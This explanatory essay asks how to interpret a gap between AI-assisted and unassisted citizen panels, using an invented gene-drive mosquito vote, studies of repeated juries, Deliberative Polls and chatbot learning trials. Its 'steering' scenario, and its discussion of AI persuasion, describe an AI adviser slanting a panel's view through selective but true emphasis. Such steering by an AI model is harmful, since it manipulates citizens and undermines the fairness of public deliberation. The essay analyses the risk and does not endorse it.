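# When AI-Assisted and Unassisted Deliberation Disagree: How to Interpret the Difference

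## Two deliberating bodies, one question, two answers

Public authorities sometimes give a group of ordinary people time to learn about a hard question and discuss it, then ask what they think. Some of these groups now use AI in the process. If a comparable group considers the same question without AI, the two may well give different answers, and somebody then has to work out what the difference means. The group with AI may have understood the question better, but it may also have picked up the leanings of the system it consulted.

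A hypothetical case with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A government wants to know whether it should release gene-drive mosquitoes to fight malaria. A gene drive is engineered DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, compared with about half for an ordinary gene, so it can spread through a wild population from a fairly small release. One version would shrink the mosquito population, while another would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the malaria parasite. The government draws two panels of 20 people by lot from the same population and gives both the same question, briefing papers and number of days. Members of one panel can also consult an AI system. At the end, everyone votes privately. In the panel without AI, 8 people (40%) approve the release, compared with 12 (60%) in the panel with AI.

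The panel with AI is an assisted body, a deliberating group whose members use AI for information, argument, facilitation or drafting. The other panel is an unassisted body, a comparable group that deliberates on the same question without AI. The adviser is the AI system that the assisted body uses, whatever its role. The 20-point gap is a divergence, meaning any difference between the two bodies' conclusions, regardless of its cause.

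### Mini-publics and Deliberative Polls

Both panels are mini-publics, or small groups of citizens who are usually chosen by lot or quota and meet to learn about and discuss a public question. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are the best-known kinds. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,000 such processes worldwide, most familiar from government but also used by museums, banks and pension funds.

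Citizens' assemblies vary, but a typical one runs roughly as follows. An authority sets the question. Organisers send invitations at random, then select among those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and so on. The members read an information pack, then hear from and question experts and people with a stake in the matter. They talk in small groups, each with a facilitator who keeps the discussion moving and makes sure quieter members get a turn. Finally, they draft recommendations together, vote on them and hand them to the authority, which usually doesn't have to follow them.

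A Deliberative Poll is a mini-public with a survey at each end. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in 1988, and according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* researchers have since held over 150 of them in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. The procedure is fairly fixed:

1. Researchers survey a random, representative sample of the public on the issue.
2. They invite the people in the sample to spend a weekend in one place, and send them balanced briefing materials, which they also publish.
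3. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators, and each group works out questions to ask.
4. Competing experts and politicians answer those questions.
5. The researchers put the original survey questions to the participants again.

For one such event, Tomorrow's Europe, Fishkin and Luskin describe a further questionnaire given when participants arrived. This helps to separate what participants picked up at home after the invitation from what changed after they arrived.

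A citizens' assembly tries to produce a text that most of its members can support, whereas a Deliberative Poll doesn't seek agreement and reports the share of people who give each answer before and after deliberation. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. Stanford University presents such changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. This is a strong interpretation, and it depends on the briefing being balanced and on the group discussions not having shifted opinions for reasons unrelated to the merits.

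Like a Deliberative Poll, the invented panels report their results as a count of individual votes, but they are much smaller. Stanford's weekend samples have typically had at least about 200 people, and as many as 466. With 20 people in a panel, each vote is worth five percentage points, and the two panels differ by only four votes.

### What the adviser can do

"Using AI" covers several quite different jobs, and an assisted body may give its adviser one of them or all of them.

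The adviser can inform people. Chwalisz and colleagues describe tools that turn dense information packs into podcasts, videos and images, and others that sort citizens' questions for experts. The adviser can also argue, or at least give people something to argue with. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals with one of six chatbots, encouraging them to treat it as a discussion partner. In one condition of a registered trial, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, a language model instead asks people open-ended questions about their own reasoning and offers no opinions on the topic. People in the baseline condition get no AI and write a short paragraph supporting their view.

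A model can also draft a summary of what a group has said, which a facilitator reviews and the group revises. Some organisers instead give the transcript to a model and present the result to the members as what they said. Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own outputs. AI's role in facilitation varies similarly, from private prompts that help a novice facilitator to automated moderators that decide who speaks when.

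Of the tasks AI can do in a deliberation, drafting is the closest to the conclusion. *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper on online political discussion, tests a method called Dynamic Deliberation, in which AI writes consensus statements and participants vote on them, repeating the process between rounds of discussion.

Chwalisz and colleagues sort all these uses by whether they strengthen a human capacity or replace it, a distinction they borrow from David Krakauer. They are concerned with what happens to citizens' skills, but the distinction also matters for interpreting a divergence. An adviser that selects the evidence, or writes the sentence on which everyone votes, has many ways to influence a vote on mosquitoes, while a translation tool that lets two members understand each other has few obvious ones. Saying that the assisted body approved and the unassisted body did not is therefore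 an incomplete description without an account of the adviser's role.

### Where the question comes from

The problem arises in practice in mini-publics. It also arises in writing about humanity's long-term future, where the stakes are much higher and people are expected to rely much more on AI advice.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the idea of a "long reflection". In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill describes it as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. In Ord's book *The Precipice*, quoted at length in the forum post *what is existential security*, it is the second of three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of existential catastrophe and keeps it low, then reflects, and only then sets about achieving its potential. The phases come in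 this order because some choices, such as how to settle and transform the rest of the universe, may be irreversible.

Early versions of the idea involved a very long period of reflection. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes MacAskill in 2018 imagining 10 billion people working on these questions for 10,000 years, and elsewhere wondering about a million years. These figures should not be relied on. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent blog essay in favour of the idea, Ord did not intend it as a very exact proposal.

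The expected length has since shrunk because of AI. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a global convention might spend one month on a constitution for a world with advanced AI, adopt a temporary arrangement that lasts a year, then renegotiate and continue for as long as it needs to. This could still take thousands of years if the people in charge want to do all the thinking themselves rather than defer to AI advisers. Otherwise it might take months. The timetable therefore depends largely on how far people can rely on the AI advisers.

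Torges thinks this conflates two activities. One is learning, where there is a fact of the matter and AI can help enormously. The other, which he calls becoming, is a change in what a person values. Suppose an AI system simulates someone's future reflection and reports that with enough thought they would come to care above all about a particular crystalline structure. They don't care about it now, and only going through the reflection, not reading the report, could change that. There are also many ways to reflect, and he thinks none is uniquely correct, so he asks which one a person should trust if they give different results. The two mosquito panels raise that question on a much smaller scale.

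Finnveden (2024), in *Project ideas*, expects that AI could make careful investigation of hard questions much easier. He also expects that AI could become far better than people at persuasion, so that people's beliefs would depend less on what is true and more on what those who control the AI want them to believe. He adds that people whose ethical deliberation has gone badly may no longer share the standards by which others would call it bad. If he is right, an assisted body's satisfaction with its own process is weak evidence that the process went well, and some outside comparison would help.

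An unassisted body working on the same question is one candidate for that comparison. Hewitt and colleagues propose something close to it for present-day chatbots. They take the opinion changes in past Deliberative Polls as a standard and compare them with the changes that follow a conversation with a chatbot about the same proposals. This standard is attractive because people who disagree about which way opinion ought to move can still agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way of moving it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a substantial divergence from the polls would raise concerns about bias or manipulation. They also acknowledge that agreement with the polls would not show that the chatbot works on people's minds in the same way, and that some kinds of influence might be better for people's understanding than a Deliberative Poll is. If so, a divergence could count in the chatbot's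 favour.

Their comparison also differs from the invented case because AI is not the only thing that varies. It compares a private chat of about ten minutes with a structured event that included briefing materials, experts and other citizens. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, is closer to the invented case. Its randomized experiment, held in Finland in spring 2026, involved about 400 university students, who deliberated on the use of AI in higher education. The researchers separately varied the use of AI in learning about the topic and its use in integrating the different viewpoints. With this design, one can ask whether there was a divergence and which of the adviser's jobs produced it.

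### Five explanations for the same 20 points

Five candidate explanations cover most of what people are likely to say about the mosquito panels.

- Better information: the adviser supplied relevant facts or arguments that the unassisted body lacked, and members voted differently because of them.
- Steering: the adviser's own leaning, and not the merits, moved the conclusion, whether or not anybody intended it.
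- Noise: two panels that organisers treat identically will also differ, through the luck of the draw and the turns that the talk happens to take.
- Error on the unassisted side: the unassisted body had the facts it needed and reasoned badly with them, in a way the adviser helped the other body to avoid.
- Two sound reflections: neither body made a mistake, and they ended in different places because they came to weigh the same considerations differently.

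Each of these can produce 8 approvals from one panel and 12 from the other. The table gives an invented example of each and the number of approvals the assisted panel would have reached without its adviser.

| Explanation | What happened in the invented case | Assisted panel's approvals with the adviser off |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Four members expected the release to wipe out several other species. The adviser pointed them to sound evidence against this, and they changed their minds. | 8 |
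| Steering | The adviser's answers dwelt on deaths from malaria and passed quickly over ecological doubts. Every statement was true. Four members gave way. | 8 |
| Noise | The draw put four more people who already favoured release into the assisted panel. The adviser changed no votes. | 12 |
| Error on the unassisted side | Both panels began with a majority against. In the unassisted room four waverers fell in with it. In the assisted room, summaries kept the minority's arguments in view. | 8 |
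| Two sound reflections | Both panels understood the facts. One came to care most about the children who would die, the other about permanently altering a wild species. | 8 or 12, depending on whether the adviser's questions set the direction of the talk |

The government sees only the two vote counts, which are the same in every row. It cannot see the last column, because a panel that has deliberated once cannot deliberate again with a fresh mind. Even if the government could see it, the column would mostly help identify noise, since information, steering and error on the unassisted side all leave the figure at 8. To tell these three apart, the government would have to know what the adviser contributed, whether it was accurate and fairly chosen, and whether the same material would have moved people if it had come from another source.

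More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Of the four extra approvals, two might come from better information, one from steering and one from the draw. The effects can also offset each other. If better information added six approvals and an unlucky draw removed two, the gap would still be four. Because effects can cancel out, identical votes from the two panels would not prove that the adviser had no effect.

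Meanwhile, the government has to decide whether to release the mosquitoes, and a majority of one panel favors release while a majority of the other opposes it. People who agree on everything so far may still disagree about which panel has to explain the difference, and which panel's answer should stand until it does.

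## How much two identical panels differ by chance

To interpret the 20-point gap between the invented mosquito panels, we need some idea of how large a gap could have appeared by chance even if neither panel had used AI.

### Where noise comes from

Random selection is the easiest source of chance differences to quantify. Suppose the population splits evenly on releasing the mosquitoes, and the government draws two panels of 20 at random. More than a quarter of the time, one panel will start with at least four more supporters than the other. Organisers can reduce such differences with quotas, but quotas for age and sex help only to the extent that age and sex predict people's views on gene drives.

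Discussion adds more noise. If the first speaker worries about ecology, the second may pick up the same theme, and by the time a supporter of release gets a turn, the group may have settled what the question is about. In a cascade like this, a small accident at the start grows because people respond to one another. The outcome also depends on the facilitator, who decides who speaks next and when to move on, and on the day, because a witness can present well in one session and poorly in another.

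*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments with 4,581 people in total. The researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to parallel "worlds" that had no contact with each other, and asked everyone about the same issues. In some worlds, participants could see which way each party was leaning so far. According to an account quoted in Legally Sociable's *Sociology experiment shows how parties can flip positions* (2019), on most of the 20 issues Democrats supported the position in at least one world and rejected it in at least one other, and so did Republicans. The side a party took depended heavily on how a few early participants answered.

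Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had found something similar with music in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*. They had 14,341 participants download unfamiliar songs, only some of whom knew what earlier participants had chosen. The stronger the social influence, the harder it was to predict which songs would succeed.

Participants in both experiments saw others' choices but not their reasons, and could not object or ask questions, so neither experiment involved deliberation. In a jury, however, someone can reply to an early speaker's weak argument. Chance differences in order can clearly flip a group's position, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens when people talk for several days, which would require running the same panel twice.

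### Two pairs of citizens' juries

Organisers rarely run two identical panels, because juries are expensive. Comparing separate juries is also hard, because published reports are often incomplete. Thomas, Sims and colleagues (2016), in *CJCheck Stage 1*, reviewed 38 published studies of health juries and found that none fully reported the items on a 17-point checklist. Only 11 adequately described how often and when the jurors deliberated. Thomas and colleagues also accept that juries using the same method could legitimately reach different outcomes.

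Researchers at the University of Manchester have run two pairs of juries on health data. *Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) describes the more recent pair, which considered eight uses of anonymised patient records. A jury of 18 people met in Manchester for four days, and another 18 met in York a week later, with the same question, witnesses and facilitators. The organisers matched the juries closely, with nine women and nine men in each and the same spread of answers to a recruitment question about sharing medical records for research. Jurors privately answered yes, no or unsure for each use, before and after the jury. The table gives the number who answered yes.

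| Proposed use of patient data | Manchester, before and after | York, before and after | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics recognise strokes | 15, 17 | 15, 18 | 1 |
| Finding frail elderly patients who need extra care | 16, 9 | 14, 13 | 4 |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 12, 13 | 11, 16 | 3 |
| Planning for demand in emergency departments | 13, 10 | 13, 13 | 3 |
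| A drug company's study of diabetes prescribing | 8, 13 | 10, 14 | 1 |
| A software company's tool for diagnosing sepsis | 8, 15 | 5, 15 | 0 |
| A developer's fitness app | 2, 1 | 5, 1 | 0 |
| A health club chain's study of heart attack risk | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 0 |

Frailty was approved by 9 of 18 jurors in Manchester and 13 of 18 in York, which is weak evidence of a real difference between the juries. If the 22 approvals were divided between the two juries at random, a gap at least this wide would occur about 31% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The test also treats jurors as independent of one another, which makes the gap look more impressive than it is. Half of the Manchester jurors who had approved of frailty changed their minds, while York's total barely changed, but this is the widest of eight gaps and would be misleading to quote alone. On the other seven proposals, the majority was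 on the same side in both juries.

However, York finished with at least as many approvals as Manchester on all eight proposals. In total, Manchester went from 79 approvals to 78, while York went from 77 to 90. This difference could still be chance, because the same 18 people answered all eight questions and one turn in the conversation could shift several answers at once. It could also reflect differences between the juries, since York's jurors came from a different region and met second. Several jurors, particularly in York, thought the questioning of witnesses seemed "rehearsed", which Tully and colleagues attribute to the witnesses having answered similar questions the week before.

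The two juries emphasized different concerns on the first four proposals in the table. Manchester's jurors gave most weight to the worry that nobody would fund the resulting improvements, followed by stigma and an unequal distribution of resources. York's jurors gave most weight to public awareness and data breaches. Much of the discussion of frailty concerned whether the health service could deliver the extra care, and both jurors the researchers cite on this were in Manchester. These facts are consistent with a cascade around one practical worry, but that is a guess because nobody recorded the sessions.

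The earlier pair is a slightly cleaner comparison because both juries came from Greater Manchester. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) had two juries of 17 hear the same five witnesses over three days. They asked the juries whether a health service body should be allowed to link family doctor and hospital records to create new ones, and who should then have access. The juries gave very similar reasons, and both treated public benefit as a key justification for access, but jury 2 was more cautious. Jury 1 voted 17 to 0 to allow the new records, and jury 2 voted 13 to 4. Under the same test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

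Jury 2 was more cautious than jury 1 about some requests for access, but not all. Only 6 of its members would give access to local authorities planning care homes, compared with 10 in jury 1, and the figures were the same for a private company comparing deaths after surgery. But all 17 would give access to the health service staff who decide which services to fund, compared with 15 in jury 1. The form of the question also mattered, because the closing questionnaire offered several conditional versions of yes. Nobody in either jury chose a plain no.

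Together, the two pairs of juries give final vote counts on 18 questions: the eight proposals, seven kinds of organisation seeking access, and three votes that the 2018 juries took while writing their reports. On five of the 18, the juries finished more than 20 points apart. The widest gap in each pair was four votes, the same as between the invented mosquito panels. A gap of that size is therefore fairly ordinary between juries that organisers tried to treat identically, without AI.

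### Repeating the same people, and repeating a larger panel

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, removed chance differences in jury membership by bringing the same jury back for a similar case. They changed the pseudonyms that participants saw so that members would not realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, across 1,403 participants and 259 online trials, groups were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time. The figure was about 46% when the researchers combined the votes of people who had not deliberated.

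This is reassuring about juries, but it does not show how far two different juries would agree. Some of the consistency arose from group polarization, in which discussion strengthens whatever majority a group starts with. Polarization makes a single jury's verdicts more consistent, but it drives apart two juries that start on opposite sides. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one panel of 20 starts with 11 supporters and another with 9, and that discussion moves them to 14 and 6. Each panel might give the same answer again next week, yet the gap between them has grown from two votes to eight. The 63% is also hard to interpret as an error rate, because the cases were similar but not identical, and some changes of verdict may have been reasonable.

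Larger panels seem steadier, at least in the direction opinion moves. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electric utilities in Texas held Deliberative Polls on how to meet future demand for power, each with roughly 170 to 230 customers. *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* (Luskin, Fishkin and Plane, 1999) used the series to check whether accidents were producing the results. The researchers worried most about an especially eloquent or charismatic expert, but also listed the moderators' behaviour and the order of topics. The experts varied a great deal between polls, with 141 of the 231 appearing only once. Even so, in the first three polls, which used very similar questionnaires, the researchers found no item on which opinion moved significantly in opposite directions in different polls. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) reports a rise in all eight polls in the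 share of customers who wanted their utility to pursue energy efficiency first.

The size of the shifts was less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for importing power from outside the region began at 0.30 in each of the first three polls and ended at 0.37 in Corpus Christi, 0.44 in Shreveport and 0.55 in Abilene. Some of that spread may reflect real differences, since each utility polled its own customers, who may have had different reasons to like the idea. In the five later polls, support for deregulation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, mostly by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. Both accounts come from people who helped run the polls and who stress the similarities. Still, a finding that reappears in eight cities with mostly different experts is much less likely to be an accident than one from a single panel.

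### How wide a gap has to be

The mosquito case needs a more exact measure, and the usual one is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. By convention, researchers take a gap seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors, since chance alone produces a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

If panel members voted independently, the variance of the panel's approval share would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, where *m* is the number of members and *p* is their underlying rate of approval. But their votes are not independent, because they have talked for days with the same facilitator and witnesses. Let *r* be the correlation between votes within a panel. It is 0 if knowing one member's vote doesn't help predict the others', and 1 if everyone in a panel always votes alike.

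The variance of the total number of approvals has one term for each of the *m* members, plus one for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of members. A pair's term is *r* times as large as a member's. Adding these up and dividing by *m*² gives:

variance of the panel's share = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

The second bracket is the design effect. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.1, it equals 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. A panel of 20 therefore carries about as much information as seven people who never met, because the correlation, though small, applies to every pair of panelists.

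In the invented case, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for both panels. With one panel on each side, the naive standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.24/20), or 15.5 points. Multiplying by the square root of 2.9 raises it to 26.4 points, so the 20-point gap is about 0.8 standard errors. A gap of two standard errors would be about 53 points, for example with 5 approvals in one panel and 16 in the other.

Suppose the government runs ten panels of 20 people on each side, 400 people in all, and again finds 40% approval without AI and 60% with it. The naive standard error is 4.9 points, which would put the gap at about four standard errors and make it look overwhelming. The corrected standard error is 8.3 points, which puts the gap at about 2.4 standard errors, still fairly good evidence that chance alone didn't produce it. A 20-point gap would reach two standard errors only with at least seven panels on each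 side.

All of this depends on *r*, and 0.1 is an assumption. The next table repeats the invented calculation with other values.

| Within-panel correlation *r* | Design effect | Ten panels a side: standard error, and gap in standard errors | One panel a side: standard error, and gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.9 points, 4.1 | 15.5 points, 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 6.8 points, 2.9 | 21.6 points, 0.9 |
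| 0.1 | 2.9 | 8.3 points, 2.4 | 26.4 points, 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 10.7 points, 1.9 | 33.9 points, 0.6 |

With one panel a side, the gap falls short of two standard errors whatever the value of *r*. With ten, it exceeds two standard errors when *r* is low, but falls short once *r* passes a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. The paired health juries roughly suggest an *r* below 0.05, because the squared gaps over their 18 questions come to about 1.4 times what independent voting would produce. But there were only two pairs, and the organisers had matched the jurors on their views about privacy, which probably kept the juries closer together than a simple lottery would have. The government could get a better estimate by running several panels a side and measuring how much those on the same side differ, but it cannot estimate *r* from one panel with AI and one without.

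Larger panels would not help much. If *r* stayed at 0.1, the gap between two panels of unlimited size would still have a standard error of about 22 points, because an early remark or a brisk facilitator affects everyone in the room. Adding more panels does help if they are separate. If all ten assisted panels had the same facilitator, or heard the same witness in a joint session, their results would tend to be similar and would provide less information than ten separate panels. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also influence one another, so 200 participants do not provide 200 independent opinions.

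### Using each panel's starting views

Surveying panelists before deliberation is an easy way to remove some of the noise. Suppose the invented assisted panel started with 12 supporters and the unassisted panel with 8, and nobody changed their mind. The final votes differ by 20 points, but the change in each panel is zero, so the whole gap comes from who was drawn for each panel. Comparing changes also makes the estimate more precise when final views follow initial ones closely, because each person acts as their own baseline. If the correlation between initial and final views is below 0.5, subtracting the initial views adds more variation than it removes.

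Subtracting each panel's starting count from its final count can also mislead. In the 2018 pair, the number of jurors who would give university researchers access to the records rose from 9 to 15 in jury 1 and stayed at 14 in jury 2. The final counts differ by one vote but the changes differ by six, largely because 14 of the 17 people in jury 2 supported access at the start, which left little room for an increase. It is usually better to compare people who started with the same opinion, or to use a regression that includes each person's initial view.

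On frailty, comparing changes makes the juries seem further apart. Manchester lost seven approvals and York lost one, which raises the gap from about 1.4 naive standard errors to about 1.8, still below two even before any correction for the design effect. Adjusting for starting views also corrects only for differences in who was selected. The Manchester and York juries began almost level and separated during the four days, so a survey taken on the first morning could not have adjusted for that.

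Suppose the government randomly assigns 20 panels to the two conditions, adjusts for starting views and still finds a gap well beyond two standard errors. It can then be fairly confident that something about having the adviser changed the votes, but it still would not know whether the cause was better information, steering or help in avoiding an error. Running more panels would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not separate these causes. If every assisted panel consults the same adviser, adding panels will not average out the adviser's mistakes either.

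## What it means for one body to be better informed

People who trust the adviser in the mosquito case will probably say that its panel was better informed. A quiz could measure how much each panel knew, but a higher score matters only if knowing more brings people closer to the conclusion they ought to reach. The claim therefore needs some account of what that conclusion is.

### The view a person would hold with full information

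Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, call it the full-consideration attitude: the view a person would hold with unlimited information, after unlimited reflection. They express attitudes as numbers from 0 (fully opposed) to 1 (fully in favour), and they assume that the full-consideration attitude is the one that best fits the person's own values and interests. They then score an actual attitude by how close it comes:

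appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

Suppose two panelists both finish at 0.4 approval for releasing the mosquitoes. With unlimited time and information, one would settle at 0.7 and the other at 0.1, so each has an appropriateness of 0.7. If an adviser moves both to 0.6, the first panelist's appropriateness rises to 0.9 and the second's falls to 0.5. The standard is relative to each person, so neither 40% nor 60% approval is the better-informed figure in itself.

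Luskin and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude. They use it as a reference point for thinking about deliberation, which only requires supposing that it exists.

Other political scientists have tried to estimate something close to it under the name "enlightened preferences". Jane Mansbridge, quoted in Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, defines these as the preferences people would have with perfect information, including the hindsight they would gain by living out the consequences of each option before choosing. Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Althaus made the idea calculable by using a much lower standard, which counts a person as fully informed if they get top marks on a measure of general political knowledge, usually a short quiz.

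### Simulating an informed public

The calculation has four steps:

1. Survey a large sample on the policy question, record each person's social characteristics (age, income, education and so on) and score their political knowledge.
2. Fit a regression that predicts opinion from knowledge, social characteristics and the interaction between them.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, leave everything else as it is, and use the regression to predict what each person would now say.
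4. Average the predictions and compare them with the real result. The difference is the "information effect".

With knowledge *K* running from 0 to 1 and a social characteristic *X*, the regression is:

log-odds of approval = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *d*(*K* × *X*)

The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. Setting *K* to 1 gives the prediction for a fully informed person with the same *X*.

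A hypothetical survey on the mosquitoes shows why the method involves more than asking knowledgeable people what they think. In the example, half the population is rural and half is urban.

| | Approval among the less informed | Approval among the well informed | Share who are well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| City | 60% | 70% | 60% |

Actual approval is 45%. A poll of well-informed people alone would find 62.5%, mostly because three-quarters of them live in cities. The simulation gives rural people the views of well-informed rural people, and city people the views of well-informed city people, which produces 55% approval.

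Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, applied a version of this method to the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. They used a survey of 2,067 people with six knowledge questions, and counted the 26% who reached the level of a perfect score as fully informed. Leave won 51.9% of the actual vote but only 41.3% in their simulated fully informed electorate, which would have reversed the result. This 10.6-point difference is unusually large. The studies they review of elections in the United States, Canada, Sweden and elsewhere found effects of roughly 2 to 5 points, and no party or ideology consistently gained.

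The estimated gain also depends a good deal on the model. A year earlier, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, used a simpler regression on the same survey and found a gain for Remain of 5.1 points, about half the later estimate. Less than half of the difference arises because the earlier figure starts from the votes respondents reported and the later one from the official result.

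A more basic objection is that knowledgeable people may differ from others in ways the survey doesn't measure. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens use the example of statins, which reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins can still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people who were already at risk. Likewise, someone who moves in affluent circles may pick up political knowledge there, along with cultural attitudes that affect their vote. They are arguing against giving knowledgeable voters more power, but the point applies equally to the simulation, which would attribute the effect of those attitudes to knowledge.

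Controlling for more traits doesn't always improve the estimate. The regression should hold a trait fixed if it leads people to learn and separately affects their opinions, but if learning changes the trait, holding it fixed hides part of the effect of learning. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen think learning changes party loyalty, so they ran the model both with and without it. The information effect moved only from 9.7 to 10.6 points, but nobody can run the same check on a trait that the survey didn't record.

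A Deliberative Poll avoids this problem because it compares people with their own earlier views, though it adds the influence of the group. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to one sample, and both indicated that political awareness has a strong impact across a range of prominent policy areas. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is some evidence that the effect of information is real. Still, Ahlstrom-Vij follows Althaus in doubting that a weekend is enough, because on their view being informed includes background knowledge and habits of thought that take much longer to acquire. An adviser that answers questions for a few days would have the same limitation.

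### Learning, accuracy and changes of mind

Saying that the assisted panel voted differently because it was better informed combines three claims: its members learned more than the other panel's members, what they learned was accurate and balanced, and the learning caused the change in their votes. Each can be true without the others. Luskin and colleagues similarly distinguish the accuracy and balance of a person's thinking from the attitude it supports, so two people can hold the same view based on very different understanding.

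Whether people learn more with AI depends heavily on what they would have used otherwise. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked them about crime rates or vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but about as much as Google users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements before and after. On the scale of the statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search added only 0.02. The interval around 0.02 runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so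 the trial doesn't exclude a moderate advantage for either tool.

Before the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) assigned 1,463 California voters to either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide, so both groups had access to the same facts. Chatbot users did 18% better on questions answered deep in the guide, but no better on those answered in its opening. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, when everyone took a similar quiz without either tool, the groups scored the same.

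If the unassisted mosquito panel could search the web, these trials give little reason to expect that it knew much less than the assisted panel. If it had only the briefing papers, it is more likely that the assisted panel knew more. But the trials used chatbots from 2024, and current systems are far more capable, so an adviser built today could well do better. The government should test the panelists' knowledge rather than ask them how much they learned. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), which evaluates a chatbot that advises voters, found that people who already viewed AI favourably reported learning more from it.

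Mini-publics without AI can also produce knowledge and pass it on. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) pooled experiments on 13 citizen panels in five American states. Each panel studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a one-page statement for other voters. The experiments tested 10,872 of those voters, not the panelists. White voters who had read the statement gave confident correct answers about 10 percentage points more often than those who hadn't, and among Hispanic voters the difference was about 7 points. People with less formal education gained as much as people with more. Because the test items came from the statements themselves, the scores show that readers absorbed what the panels wrote, but not whether the panels chose the right facts. The ballot measures were also mostly more technical than moral.

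Balance is harder to test than accuracy, because a person can learn only true things and still get a lopsided picture if someone else chose which ones to mention. Luettgau and colleagues have good evidence on accuracy, since belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell. They also found that researching a topic moved people's political views in a progressive direction, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. The facts on those topics may have favoured progressive views. But both tools may also have drawn on material with the same slant, and comparing them would not reveal it.

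It is not obvious what balance requires. Luskin and colleagues describe balanced thinking as containing considerations that favour opposing sides in "equal or representative proportions", but equal and representative proportions can conflict. If nine good studies found that gene drives spare other species and one found that they don't, giving each side equal time would misinform the panel about the state of the evidence. Equal time makes more sense when the question is whether people should permanently alter a wild species, because there is no tally of findings to represent.

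The claim that learning changed people's views has the weakest support. In the California experiment, the chatbot improved people's answers but had no clear effect on how they voted, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Hewitt and colleagues, who compared chatbots with Deliberative Polls, found that about 44% of people who discussed policy with a chatbot said it had changed their views on some proposal. Across proposals, the average changes tended to resemble those in the polls. People who had chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern, so discussing policy produced it. But Hewitt and colleagues did not measure knowledge, so it is unclear whether people changed their minds because of new facts, a good argument or a confident tone.

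The chatbots may also have worked differently from the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale in the Deliberative Polls, but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

In the mosquito case, the government could check whether the panelists who corrected a mistake about other species were the same ones who came to support release. If not, better information about species is a poor explanation for the votes. If so, that explanation is more plausible but still unproven because, as Ingham and Wiens argue, panelists who learn more may be more open-minded to begin with, or more inclined to trust the adviser on everything. Measuring the effect of the facts themselves would require choosing at random who receives them.

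### Being informed about a moral question

Even if both panels knew every relevant fact about malaria and mosquitoes, they would still have to decide how much it matters that people would permanently alter a wild species. It seems that things other than facts could make a person better placed to decide this. Someone who has never heard a good argument that species have value in themselves is missing something, and arguably so is someone who has never tried to imagine losing a child to malaria.

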